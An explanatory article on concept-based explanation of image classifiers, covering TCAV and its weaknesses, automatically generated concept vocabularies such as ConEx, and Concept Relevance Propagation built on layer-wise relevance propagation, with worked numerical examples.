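# Concept-based explanation of neural networks without user-supplied concept examples

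## What does a heatmap leave out, and how does TCAV supply it from user-chosen examples?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, which studies why neural networks produce their outputs. Its methods explain a prediction using patterns that a person can name, such as fur, stripes or written letters, whereas older methods mostly use individual pixels. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which score a picture for each class on a fixed list.

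An image classifier processes a picture in a sequence of layers. In a convolutional network, the most common design in this literature, each layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input. Each filter outputs a channel, which is a grid of numbers called activations, one for each position in the picture. A high activation means that something close to the filter's pattern occurs at that position. Channels in early layers tend to respond to colours and edges, and those in later layers to textures, body parts or whole objects. The last layer combines the results into one score per class, called a logit. A middle layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid produces 100,352 unlabelled activations for each picture.

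### Where and what

The usual way to explain a single prediction is an attribution map, or heatmap, which scores each input element, such as a pixel, by how much it counted for or against the output. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a bright spot marks pixels where a small change would change the score a lot.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses a bird classifier to show what a heatmap omits. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, the map is brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer cannot tell from it whether the colour of those parts mattered, or their shape, or both, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Maps for other species don't help, because they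 almost always mark the head or upper body too, and two birds can share a bright region even if the network used entirely different features there. The map shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to guess what it is. Several kinds of evidence may also overlap at one pixel, and a single heatmap adds them together.

In this literature, a concept is a pattern that the network represents internally and that a person can recognise. A network may respond to a texture that nobody has a word for, and people use words, such as "friendly", that may match nothing in the network. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), a method from Achtibat and colleagues, starts from the network's channels. It divides a prediction among them and needs no labelled examples. TCAV, an older method from 2017, starts from examples of a concept that the user chooses.

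Both kinds of method can produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. If a network recognises dogs by the grass around them, a heatmap that outlines the dog is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, even though that looks like a mistake. The 2017 paper cites evidence that heatmaps have this problem. In work by Julius Adebayo and others, heatmaps from networks with randomised weights resembled those from trained networks.

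### TCAV step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. In the paper's running example, a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

The user gathers pictures of striped things and random photographs as counterexamples, then picks a layer $l$ of the trained network. The network processes each picture $x$ up to that layer, and the $m$ activations there form a vector $f_l(x)$. The network is not retrained.

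TCAV then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The classifier finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$ positive for striped pictures and negative for random ones, as far as possible. The points where this sum equals zero form a flat boundary in activation space, and $w$ is perpendicular to it, pointing toward the striped side. Scaled to length one, $w$ is the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ in layer $l$.

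The third step asks what happens to the zebra score if the activations of a zebra photograph move a tiny distance in the striped direction. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the logit of class $k$. The answer is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

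A positive value means that more stripes, in the network's own coordinates, would raise the zebra score for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of pictures $X_k$ of the class for which that holds:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\big]$$

Here $|X_k|$ is the number of pictures, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the derivative is positive for 170 of 200 zebra photographs, the score is 0.85.

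A linear classifier returns a vector for any two sets of pictures, even random ones, so a single score proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and run a two-sided t-test of the scores against 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. Later authors often compare against the scores of CAVs trained on random pictures instead. In one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier from 2015, the test rejected the concept "dotted" despite its high score for zebras. Stripes were the most important concept wherever the vectors passed the test. *FastCAV* (2025), which describes a faster way to compute the vectors, repeats the GoogleNet analysis and agrees with the original on stripes for zebras.

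Anyone would expect stripes to matter for zebras, so that result is better evidence that TCAV's explanations are plausible than that they are faithful to the network. A better test needs a network whose reasoning is known. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks on it, replacing the correct caption with a random word at a different rate for each, from never to always. To find out what each network had learned to use, they tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the caption should do badly. For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate, so they relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose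 with it.

The researchers then showed heatmaps from two of these networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The heatmaps led people to the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is evidence against those heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write that users almost always succeeded when they had TCAV scores, but the original study tested people only on heatmaps.

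### What the score does not measure

TCAV covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. For the northern flicker, a user might try "red" and "striped", get two fairly high scores, and stop. But the most relevant feature for that prediction was a dotted texture, according to the CRP analysis by Achtibat and colleagues. Yeh and colleagues formalize the problem with a completeness score. They take the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the concept scores alone, subtract the accuracy of guessing, and divide by the same difference for the full network. In their example, a model outputs the exclusive-or of $m$ independent coin flips, and each flip is a concept. Completeness is 1 with all $m$ concepts but drops to 0 if even one is left out, because the remaining flips give no information about the output. Real classifiers are less brittle, but a list of high TCAV scores still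 doesn't show which concepts are missing.

The TCAV score also measures how sensitive the class score is to a concept, which differs from how much the concept contributed to it. Suppose a zebra score climbs by 10 points as striping goes from 0 to 1 on some internal scale, then levels off. A zebra at 3 on that scale gets 10 points from its stripes, yet the derivative is zero because slightly more striping changes nothing. At 0, the derivative is large even though stripes have contributed nothing. TCAV also keeps only the sign of the derivative, so a concept with a tiny positive derivative for every picture scores 1.0, the same as one with large positive derivatives. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account.

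TCAV also doesn't produce a map. It gives each picture one number per concept, which doesn't show where in the picture the stripes are. The user learns which concept mattered but loses the location that a heatmap provides.

TCAV also requires someone to collect examples of each concept. This takes little work for a single concept: Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that arms mattered for the class "dumbbell". Covering everything a classifier with a thousand classes might use would take much more work. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) describe the human effort of building the example sets as the method's main burden.

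### How much the vector depends on choices

All of this assumes that the CAV for stripes is the direction that represents stripes in the network. Several studies have tested this assumption, and their results cast doubt on it.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, drawing the concept examples from ADE20k in one run and from Pascal in the other. Both are standard collections of labelled photographs. For 32 concepts, they compared the CAVs from the two runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, with 0.267 for "ceiling" and a slightly negative value for "rock". Yet within each collection, the CAVs separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it quite well. Many different directions can separate the same two sets,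 and which one becomes the CAV depends on the examples used. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using examples that resemble the network's training data.

A concept's scores can also conflict between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) proves that a step along a CAV in one layer can have the same effect, for every input, as a step along the corresponding CAV in a later layer only if the computation between the two layers is a linear map plus a part that repeats with exactly the CAV as its period. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and no detectable influence earlier on. In a network trained on synthetic shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class in one layer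 and a negative influence in the next. Even splits between layers were rare, occurring in 2.1% of the ImageNet cases and 5.5% of the synthetic ones, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 14% and 23% of cases, respectively.

*GCAV* (2025) uses a single global vector per concept, which makes TCAV scores vary less from layer to layer. But Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers encode different aspects of a concept. If so, reducing the variation hides a real difference between layers. They recommend computing CAVs in several layers and reporting them all.

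Correlated concepts are a more serious problem, because they can produce a confident wrong answer. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) shows that CAVs for "beard" and "mustache" point in similar directions, because the two occur together in the data and each classifier trains without any information about the other concept. Nicolson and colleagues showed how this can mislead in their synthetic dataset. They trained a network on pictures in which only triangles could be red, and tested the class "striped triangles". Red had a high TCAV score. But 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures contained striped triangles and the network classified every one of them correctly, so it almost certainly was not using colour. The score was high because the CAV for red also partly represented "triangle".

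Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found the same failure in a more realistic setting. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures that did not contain a certain microscope artefact, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They then audited the classifier on datasets where they had pasted the artefact into melanoma pictures at increasing rates. Importance scores based on CAVs stayed high, and those from a linear probe, a classifier that checks whether a layer's activations reveal the concept, rose as the artefact became more closely tied to melanoma in the audit data. Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the concepts and the class label together and calculates the share of a layer's variance that each explains given the others. It put the artefact's share below 1% in the last two layers in all nine audits. ICON also reports the share that no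 listed concept explains, which partly addresses the problem of the untested concept, but the user still has to supply labelled concepts.

Even with the examples and the layer fixed, the CAV varies with the random counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of counterexamples. The variance of the directional derivatives shrinks at the same rate. The variance of the TCAV score may not, because the score counts signs, and a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign for a picture whose true sensitivity is zero. Averaging the score over more runs reduces this variance in proportion to one over the number of runs.

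A subtler problem is that the linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of examples, and the direction that best separates them may not be the direction of the concept. Take a layer with two activations, where the first equals stripes plus background clutter and the second equals clutter alone. The cleanest way to detect stripes is to subtract the second from the first, so the CAV points along $(1,-1)$, although adding stripes to a picture changes only the first activation. Now suppose the class score increases with clutter and depends on nothing else. Its derivative along this CAV is negative for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0, which wrongly indicates that stripes have a strong negative influence on the class. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) documents this kind of error in a two-dimensional experiment and on synthetic birds, and concludes that CAVs from the widely used support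 vector machine can give arbitrary TCAV scores. A t-test doesn't catch the error, because it repeats from run to run. Averaging the activations of each set and taking the difference gives the correct direction in this example, $(1,0)$, provided clutter is equally common in both sets. This "difference of means" has become a popular replacement for the classifier.

Nicolson and colleagues also tried TCAV on a melanoma classifier. With random counterexamples, the CAVs for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks separated examples of the concept from counterexamples with only 50–65% accuracy. Using counterexamples in which a dermatologist had marked the concept as absent raised this to 60–75%. The TCAV scores were then consistent across layers and high for the irregular features that doctors associate with malignancy. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the CAV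 for "irregular vascular structures" than to that of any other concept, although the two should point in different directions. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores, a problem that checking only statistical significance and medical plausibility would have missed.

### Adding contribution and location

Better vectors still leave sensitivity in the place of contribution. Fel and colleagues deal with this by treating concepts as if they were pixels. They write a picture's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, $\sum_j u_j v_j$, and apply an ordinary attribution method to the weights $u_j$. TCAV's derivative is then one option among many. Another is integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of zero, concept $j$ receives

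$$u_j \int_0^1 \nabla h\Big(t \sum_i u_i v_i\Big) \cdot v_j \, dt$$

and these amounts add up to the change in the class score between the baseline and the reconstructed activations. For the zebra at 3 on the striping scale, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 10/3, and three times that gives the 10 points that the plain derivative missed. Fel and colleagues show that integrated gradients is among the methods with the best possible scores on three faithfulness measures when the concepts come from the network's penultimate layer. The catch is that the concept vectors must jointly reproduce the activations. A handful of user-chosen CAVs will rarely do so, which is one reason why researchers turned to extracting concepts automatically.

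Visual-TCAV, a 2024 method by De Santis and colleagues, explains single pictures by combining user-chosen concepts with integrated gradients. It computes the CAV as a difference of means and averages it over positions, which leaves one weight per channel. It then adds up the channels' activation grids using these weights to map where the concept occurs. Someone still has to supply example pictures of the concept.

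### Examples supplied by other models

Recent systems use AI models for that last task. In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", "wavy fur" and "friendly expression" for a golden retriever. A segmentation model, GroundedSAM, then tries to outline each attribute in the class's pictures. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of them and passes a threshold for how much of the object it covers. On ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts without any manual labelling.

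Each concept's CAV is the difference between the mean of 100 outlined segments that show the concept and the mean of 100 that show other concepts. Using segments instead of whole pictures keeps the background out of the vector. In a test of how well the CAVs matched new examples of their concepts, the average similarity was 0.68 with segments and 0.59 with full pictures. To explain a prediction, ConEx builds a map of where each concept occurs and multiplies it by a second map of where the network's evidence lies. The second map comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Finally, ConEx blanks out each concept's region and weights the concept by how much the class probability falls.

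Elisha and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and plotting the class probability as it dropped. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the area under this curve was 8.49, against 9.53 for the best competing heatmap method (lower is better). In a study with 58 participants, people matched a highlighted concept to the right set of example pictures 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, an earlier system that finds concepts by clustering. The maps work only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, ConEx can rank concepts for a whole class but cannot locate them in a picture.

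Automation also leaves TCAV's oldest limit in place, since explanations can still use only the concepts in the vocabulary. A language model now supplies that vocabulary, and the concepts it associates with a golden retriever would not include a photographer's watermark or a hospital's scanner tag. The coverage filter also favours parts of the object. Elisha and colleagues present this as an advantage, because explanations built from human-aligned concepts may reflect meaningful visual factors instead of background artefacts. For an auditor it is a drawback, because if the network relies on the background, a faithful explanation has to include it. A system that describes every dog by its ears and fur would give a plausible but unfaithful explanation in that case.

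### A question in the user's own terms

TCAV remains useful when someone already suspects that a network relies on a particular concept. The concept need not be one of the network's classes or appear in its training labels, and the user can define it in an afternoon. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to check for social bias and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a standard image classifier, which a heatmap of an apron would not have revealed.

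They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 to 4. Doctors grade it by named signs in photographs of the retina, so the relevant concepts were already defined. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one they do not. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade scored relatively high. Retinal signs tend to occur together, and this correlation could have inflated the score. But the network also often graded mild cases one step too severely, which independently suggests that it gave these aneurysms too much weight. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give them less weight at grade 1.

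## How is a prediction divided among the network's channels?

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) divides a prediction among the network's own channels by extending layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score backwards until every pixel has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced LRP to produce heatmaps. On its way to the pixels, LRP also assigns a share to every hidden activation. CRP is built on these intermediate scores, which researchers had usually ignored because they could not interpret a score for an unlabelled activation.

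### Passing the score backwards

A typical neuron $j$ multiplies each input activation $a_i$ by a learned weight $w_{ij}$, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

So $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ contributed to neuron $j$. LRP starts at the output, where the relevance is simply the class score, and works back one layer at a time. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule divides it among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions:

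$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

An input that contributed 2 of the 5 units in $z_j$ receives two-fifths of $R_j$. An input whose contribution $z_{ij}$ has the opposite sign to $z_j$ receives relevance of the opposite sign to $R_j$. Most neurons feed several neurons in the next layer, and the relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the relevance it receives from them, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

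This rule has a property called conservation: the relevance scores in each layer add up to the output. The proof takes one line:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j$$

The second step changes the order of the sums, and the third uses the definition of $z_j$. The same argument holds for every pair of neighbouring layers, so the total stays at $f(x)$ all the way to the pixels. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current leaving a junction equals the current entering it.

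The proof assumes that $z_j$ consists only of contributions from the inputs, but most networks also add a constant, the bias $b_j$. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs then receive only $(1 - b_j/z_j)R_j$, and the bias absorbs the rest. If $z_j$ is 5 and the bias is 1, the bias absorbs a fifth of the relevance. One can redistribute this share to the inputs, but must choose how to divide it among them.

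### A network with three channels

A small network shows the whole calculation. It has three inputs, $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 1$, which stand for pixels. Its three channels have only one position each:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_3) = 3, \qquad c = \text{ReLU}(x_3) = 1$$

The output is $f = 2a - b + c = 4$. Channel $a$ contributes $2 \times 3 = 6$, channel $b$ contributes $-3$, and channel $c$ contributes $1$. These contributions are the channel relevances, and they add up to the output, 4.

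Each channel then divides its relevance among the inputs. For $a$, a third of the activation came from $x_1$ and two-thirds from $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives 4. Channel $b$'s activation of 3 consists of $+4$ from $x_2$ and $-1$ from $x_3$, so $x_2$ receives $\frac{4}{3} \times (-3) = -4$ and $x_3$ receives $-\frac{1}{3} \times (-3) = 1$. The share for $x_3$ is positive because $x_3$ reduced the activation of a channel that lowers the output. Channel $c$ gives all of its relevance, 1, to $x_3$.

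| Relevance through | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| channel $a$ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| channel $b$ | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| channel $c$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all channels (ordinary heatmap) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

While all three channels are active, the formula simplifies to $f = 2x_1 + 2x_3$, so a small change in $x_2$ does not change the output. In that respect, the ordinary heatmap is correct to show $x_2$ as irrelevant. But $x_2$ is the largest input and the main source of both large channels, one of which raises the output while the other lowers it. The separate rows distinguish $x_2$ from a pixel that no channel uses, which the ordinary heatmap cannot do.

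The example also shows how relevance differs from the sensitivity that TCAV measures. The derivatives of the output with respect to $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2, −1 and 1 for every picture. If a picture contains nothing that activates $a$, the relevance of $a$ is $2 \times 0 = 0$, but the derivative with respect to $a$ is still 2.

### Masking all but the chosen channels

The first three rows of the table are concept-conditional heatmaps, each showing only the relevance that flowed through one channel. CRP computes each one by setting the relevance of every other channel to zero before passing the rest down. LRP already does this at the output, keeping the score of one class and setting the others to zero. CRP does the same in hidden layers, an idea that Achtibat and colleagues trace to a brief discussion of filtering in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

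In symbols, let $\theta$ be the conditions already in force in higher layers, such as the choice of class, and let $\theta_l$ be the set of channels to keep in layer $l$. The rule becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}^{(l-1,\,l)}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \cdot R_j^{l}(x \mid \theta)$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ and $c$ are the same and 0 otherwise. The sum equals 1 for a chosen channel and 0 for any other, so it acts as an on-off switch. In a convolutional layer the switch applies to a whole channel, at every position of its grid. Layers without conditions let everything through.

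Masking does not change the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$, because they come from the unmasked forward pass. The backward pass is therefore linear in the relevance, so the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap, as they do in the table.

The relevance of a whole channel $c$ is the sum over its positions $(p,q)$:

$$R_c^l(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{p,q} R_{(p,q,c)}^l(x \mid \theta)$$

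Because relevance is conserved, the pixel values in the channel's own map add up to the same number. A heatmap can give the wrong impression of which channel has the larger sum. Achtibat and colleagues found that "fur" contributed more than "eye" to the class score for a picture of a dog. "Eye" looks more important in the ordinary heatmap because its relevance is concentrated in a few bright pixels, while the larger amount for "fur" is spread over much of the animal.

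Users can also restrict the sum to part of the picture. In a picture of a white stork, Achtibat and colleagues compared a patch containing the beak with one containing a wing. The three most relevant channels for the beak all responded to red or orange, while those for the wing responded to textures such as fine parallel lines.

Conditions can be combined. Choosing two channels in the same layer acts like a logical OR, since the map includes relevance that passed through either of them. Choosing channels in different layers acts like AND, since the map includes only relevance that passed through all of them. In the small network, choosing $a$ and then $x_2$ leaves a relevance of 4, the part that flowed through both.

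The comparison with OR is loose because relevance can be positive or negative, so the contributions of different channels can cancel. Choosing $a$ or $b$ gives the map $(2, 0, 1)$, in which $x_2$ again has zero relevance. Grouping channels to shorten an explanation can therefore bring back the cancellation that CRP removed.

In a real network, the shares are usually much smaller than in this example. Achtibat and colleagues analysed a late layer of VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, as it processed a picture of a tabby cat. The layer has 512 channels. The most relevant channel, which responds to cat-like heads and fur, carried 5.8% of the total relevance.

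### Why practice uses several rules

The basic rule divides by $z_j$, so it can assign very large relevance scores when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of $5$ and $-4.99$, so that $z_j = 0.01$. The two inputs then receive relevance scores of $500$ and $-499$. These still sum to 1, as conservation requires, but they are so large that they would make the rest of the heatmap hard to see.

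The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inputs receive about 45.5 and −45.4, which add up to 0.09 instead of 1 because the stabiliser absorbs the other 91%. For a neuron whose $z_j$ is 10, the same ε absorbs only 1%. The rule therefore removes relevance mainly where the basic rule is least stable, but it no longer conserves relevance exactly.

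Very deep networks cause a different problem because their gradients are noisy. The ε-rule reproduces that noise because, in ReLU networks, it is very close to multiplying each input by its gradient. For the small network, which has no biases, the basic rule gives exactly this product. The gradient with respect to the inputs is $(2, 0, 2)$, and multiplying by the inputs $(1, 2, 1)$ gives the heatmap $(2, 0, 2)$.

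Other rules reduce it by favouring positive contributions. The z⁺-rule ignores negative ones altogether:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \max(0, z_{kj})} R_j$$

The γ-rule replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$, a compromise between the basic rule ($\gamma = 0$) and the z⁺-rule (very large $\gamma$). The αβ-rule lets the user weight positive and negative contributions separately.

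Achtibat and colleagues use a combination of rules that earlier work recommended. They apply the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where each neuron receives every activation from the previous layer, and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers. In the first convolutional layer they use a "flat" rule, which smooths the final map by giving an equal share to every input in the filter's window. Published recipes differ on where to use the γ-rule. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* puts it in the middle layers, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, puts it in the upper ones.

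The choice of rule changes the explanation. If the z⁺-rule replaces the basic rule between the inputs and the channels of the small network, the full −3 for channel $b$ goes to $x_2$, its only positive contributor. The map for $b$ changes from $(0, -4, 1)$ to $(0, -3, 0)$, so $x_3$ no longer gets credit for reducing $b$. The ordinary heatmap changes from $(2, 0, 2)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and both heatmaps add up to 4.

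The fractions in the z⁺-rule are never negative, so in CRP relevance cannot change sign as it passes down through the convolutional layers. In the combination of rules that Achtibat and colleagues use, negative relevance can arise only in the fully connected layers. A channel whose only effect was to suppress another convolutional channel receives no relevance, even if that suppression decided the outcome.

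*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) directly compares the rules on networks trained to classify synthetic graphs, in which the nodes carrying the signal were known. On clearly structured patterns, such as hubs and pathways, the networks were perfectly accurate, and the ε- and γ-rules put about 93–98% of the relevance on the true nodes, outperforming the αβ- and z⁺-rules. On sparse patterns, the networks were about 80% accurate, and every rule put only 17–23% of the relevance on the true nodes. The z⁺-rule is used to reduce noise, so it may help deep image classifiers more than these graph networks. But the comparison shows that the quality of an explanation can vary greatly with the rule, even for the same network.

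*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) argues that the main weakness of the modified rules is that the user has to tune their settings, or mix the rules, for each dataset. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to do the tuning, but somebody still has to choose the measure of quality that the search optimises.

The relevance scores can also depend on how the network is implemented. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations. Merging it into the neighbouring layer leaves every output unchanged but can change the scores. Achtibat and colleagues therefore convert each network to a standard form before applying the rules, a step known as canonization.

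### Tracing a concept to simpler ones

The same backward pass can show what a channel was made of in a particular picture. A channel $k$ in layer $l$ passes its relevance to the channels in the layer below, and adding up the messages over all positions in both layers gives the amount that each lower channel $i$ receives:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_{m} \sum_{n} \frac{z_{mn}}{z_n} R_n$$

Here $n$ runs over the neurons of the upper channel $k$, one for each position, and $m$ over those of the lower channel $i$. Sorting the results shows which lower channels mattered most. Achtibat and colleagues draw these results as a concept composition graph, with thicker lines for larger amounts.

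Their main example is a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, that VGG-16 classified. One relevant channel, number 102 in a late layer, responds to animals on branches. The graph traces its relevance through the two convolutional layers below. Some goes to channels that the researchers labelled "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", which account for the branch. More goes to "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads", which account for the bird. For a furry animal on a branch, the same channel could draw on fur instead of feathers. Graphs drawn from a network's weights, or from averages over a class, cannot show which channels the network used for a particular picture.

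People can also use a graph to correct the name they have given a channel. Achtibat and colleagues examined a channel that they called "animal in dry grassland" in a network's response to a picture of a leopard. Its most important components were channels for trees, leaves, grass and straw-like textures. A channel for spots also contributed, but the channel they examined was not a leopard detector.

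A graph with more than two layers needs more than one backward pass. By the time relevance from channel 102 reaches the second layer down, the pass has added together the relevance that came through every channel in the layer between. To find out how much came through "colorful feathers", CRP has to run again with two conditions, channel 102 in the upper layer and "colorful feathers" in the next. Each intermediate channel in the graph needs its own pass like this.

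The z⁺-rule gives no relevance to negative contributions, so a graph of convolutional layers shows what excited a channel but omits what inhibited it. The basic rule would include both, but with more noise.

### What conservation guarantees

Because relevance is conserved, the relevance scores of the channels in each layer add up to the output, apart from what biases and stabilisers absorb. The values in a channel's map add up to that channel's score. A user can therefore compare two channels in one layer, or the same channel in two parts of a picture. Each layer divides the same total differently, so adding the scores of channels from different layers can count the same evidence twice.

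Because relevance can be negative, a channel's share of the output can exceed 100%. In the small network, $a$ has 150% of the output and $b$ has −75%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, 10, instead gives 60% and −30%, which keeps the signs and holds every share between −100% and 100%. Achtibat and colleagues recommend this kind of normalisation for comparing a concept across pictures from different sources, because a picture with a higher class score otherwise has more relevance everywhere.

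Conservation does not determine a single correct division. Bach and colleagues showed this in the original paper with a deliberately poor rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the three channels, whose contributions are 6, −3 and 1, the rule gives 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. These add up to 4 as required, but $b$ appears to raise the output when it actually lowers it.

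Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) use a rule of the same form in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, contains skip connections, which carry activations around a block of layers and add them to the block's result. The rule divides the relevance at each such junction between the two branches in proportion to their absolute values. Suppose the skip connection supplies 3, the block supplies −1, and the relevance of the result is 2. The basic rule would assign 3 and −1, whereas theirs assigns 1.5 and 0.5, so a branch that reduced the result gets positive relevance. Both pairs sum to 2, so both rules conserve relevance. On standard measures based on inserting and deleting pixels, their method did better than the alternatives they tested, which suggests that the loss of sign did little harm to those heatmaps. It would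 matter more in CRP, where the user wants to know whether a channel counted for or against the class. Otsuki and colleagues also found that their raw maps tended to concentrate too heavily on irrelevant regions, although the rule conserves relevance exactly. They corrected this by rounding the scores to eight levels, which generally changes the total.

An input with zero relevance can still affect the output. In the small network, $x_2$ has a relevance of 0, but reducing it from 2 to 0 changes the output from 4 to 3. Channel $a$ falls from 3 to 1, which lowers the output by 4. Channel $b$ falls from 3 to 0, where ReLU stops it from falling further, and this raises the output by only 3. A channel's relevance does match the effect of removing it in this network, because the output is a weighted sum of the channels. Removing $b$, for example, raises the output by exactly 3, from 4 to 7. Deeper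 in a network, relevance may not match the effect of removal, so researchers have to test the match by ablation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the reverse error can also occur: under some rules, an input with no influence on the output can still receive relevance. The flat rule is an example, because it ignores the weights and assigns an equal share to every input, even one whose weight is zero.

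In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) say that CRP only partially conserves relevance, because filtering by single channels causes "strong dissipation" of it. They propose a competing method, DictXAI, which defines concepts in the input instead of in the network's channels. Their criticism still carries some weight, because Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the paper, were among the inventors of LRP.

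The criticism is correct for any single map. The map for $a$ adds up to 6 and the output is 4, because the mask has discarded the shares of $b$ and $c$. With hundreds of channels, the mask usually discards most of the total. In the tabby cat example, the leading channel had 5.8%, so maps for the top five channels together could cover at most 29%. Conditions in several layers reduce the amount further. If each of three conditions keeps a tenth of the relevance that reaches it, the final map accounts for a thousandth of the output.

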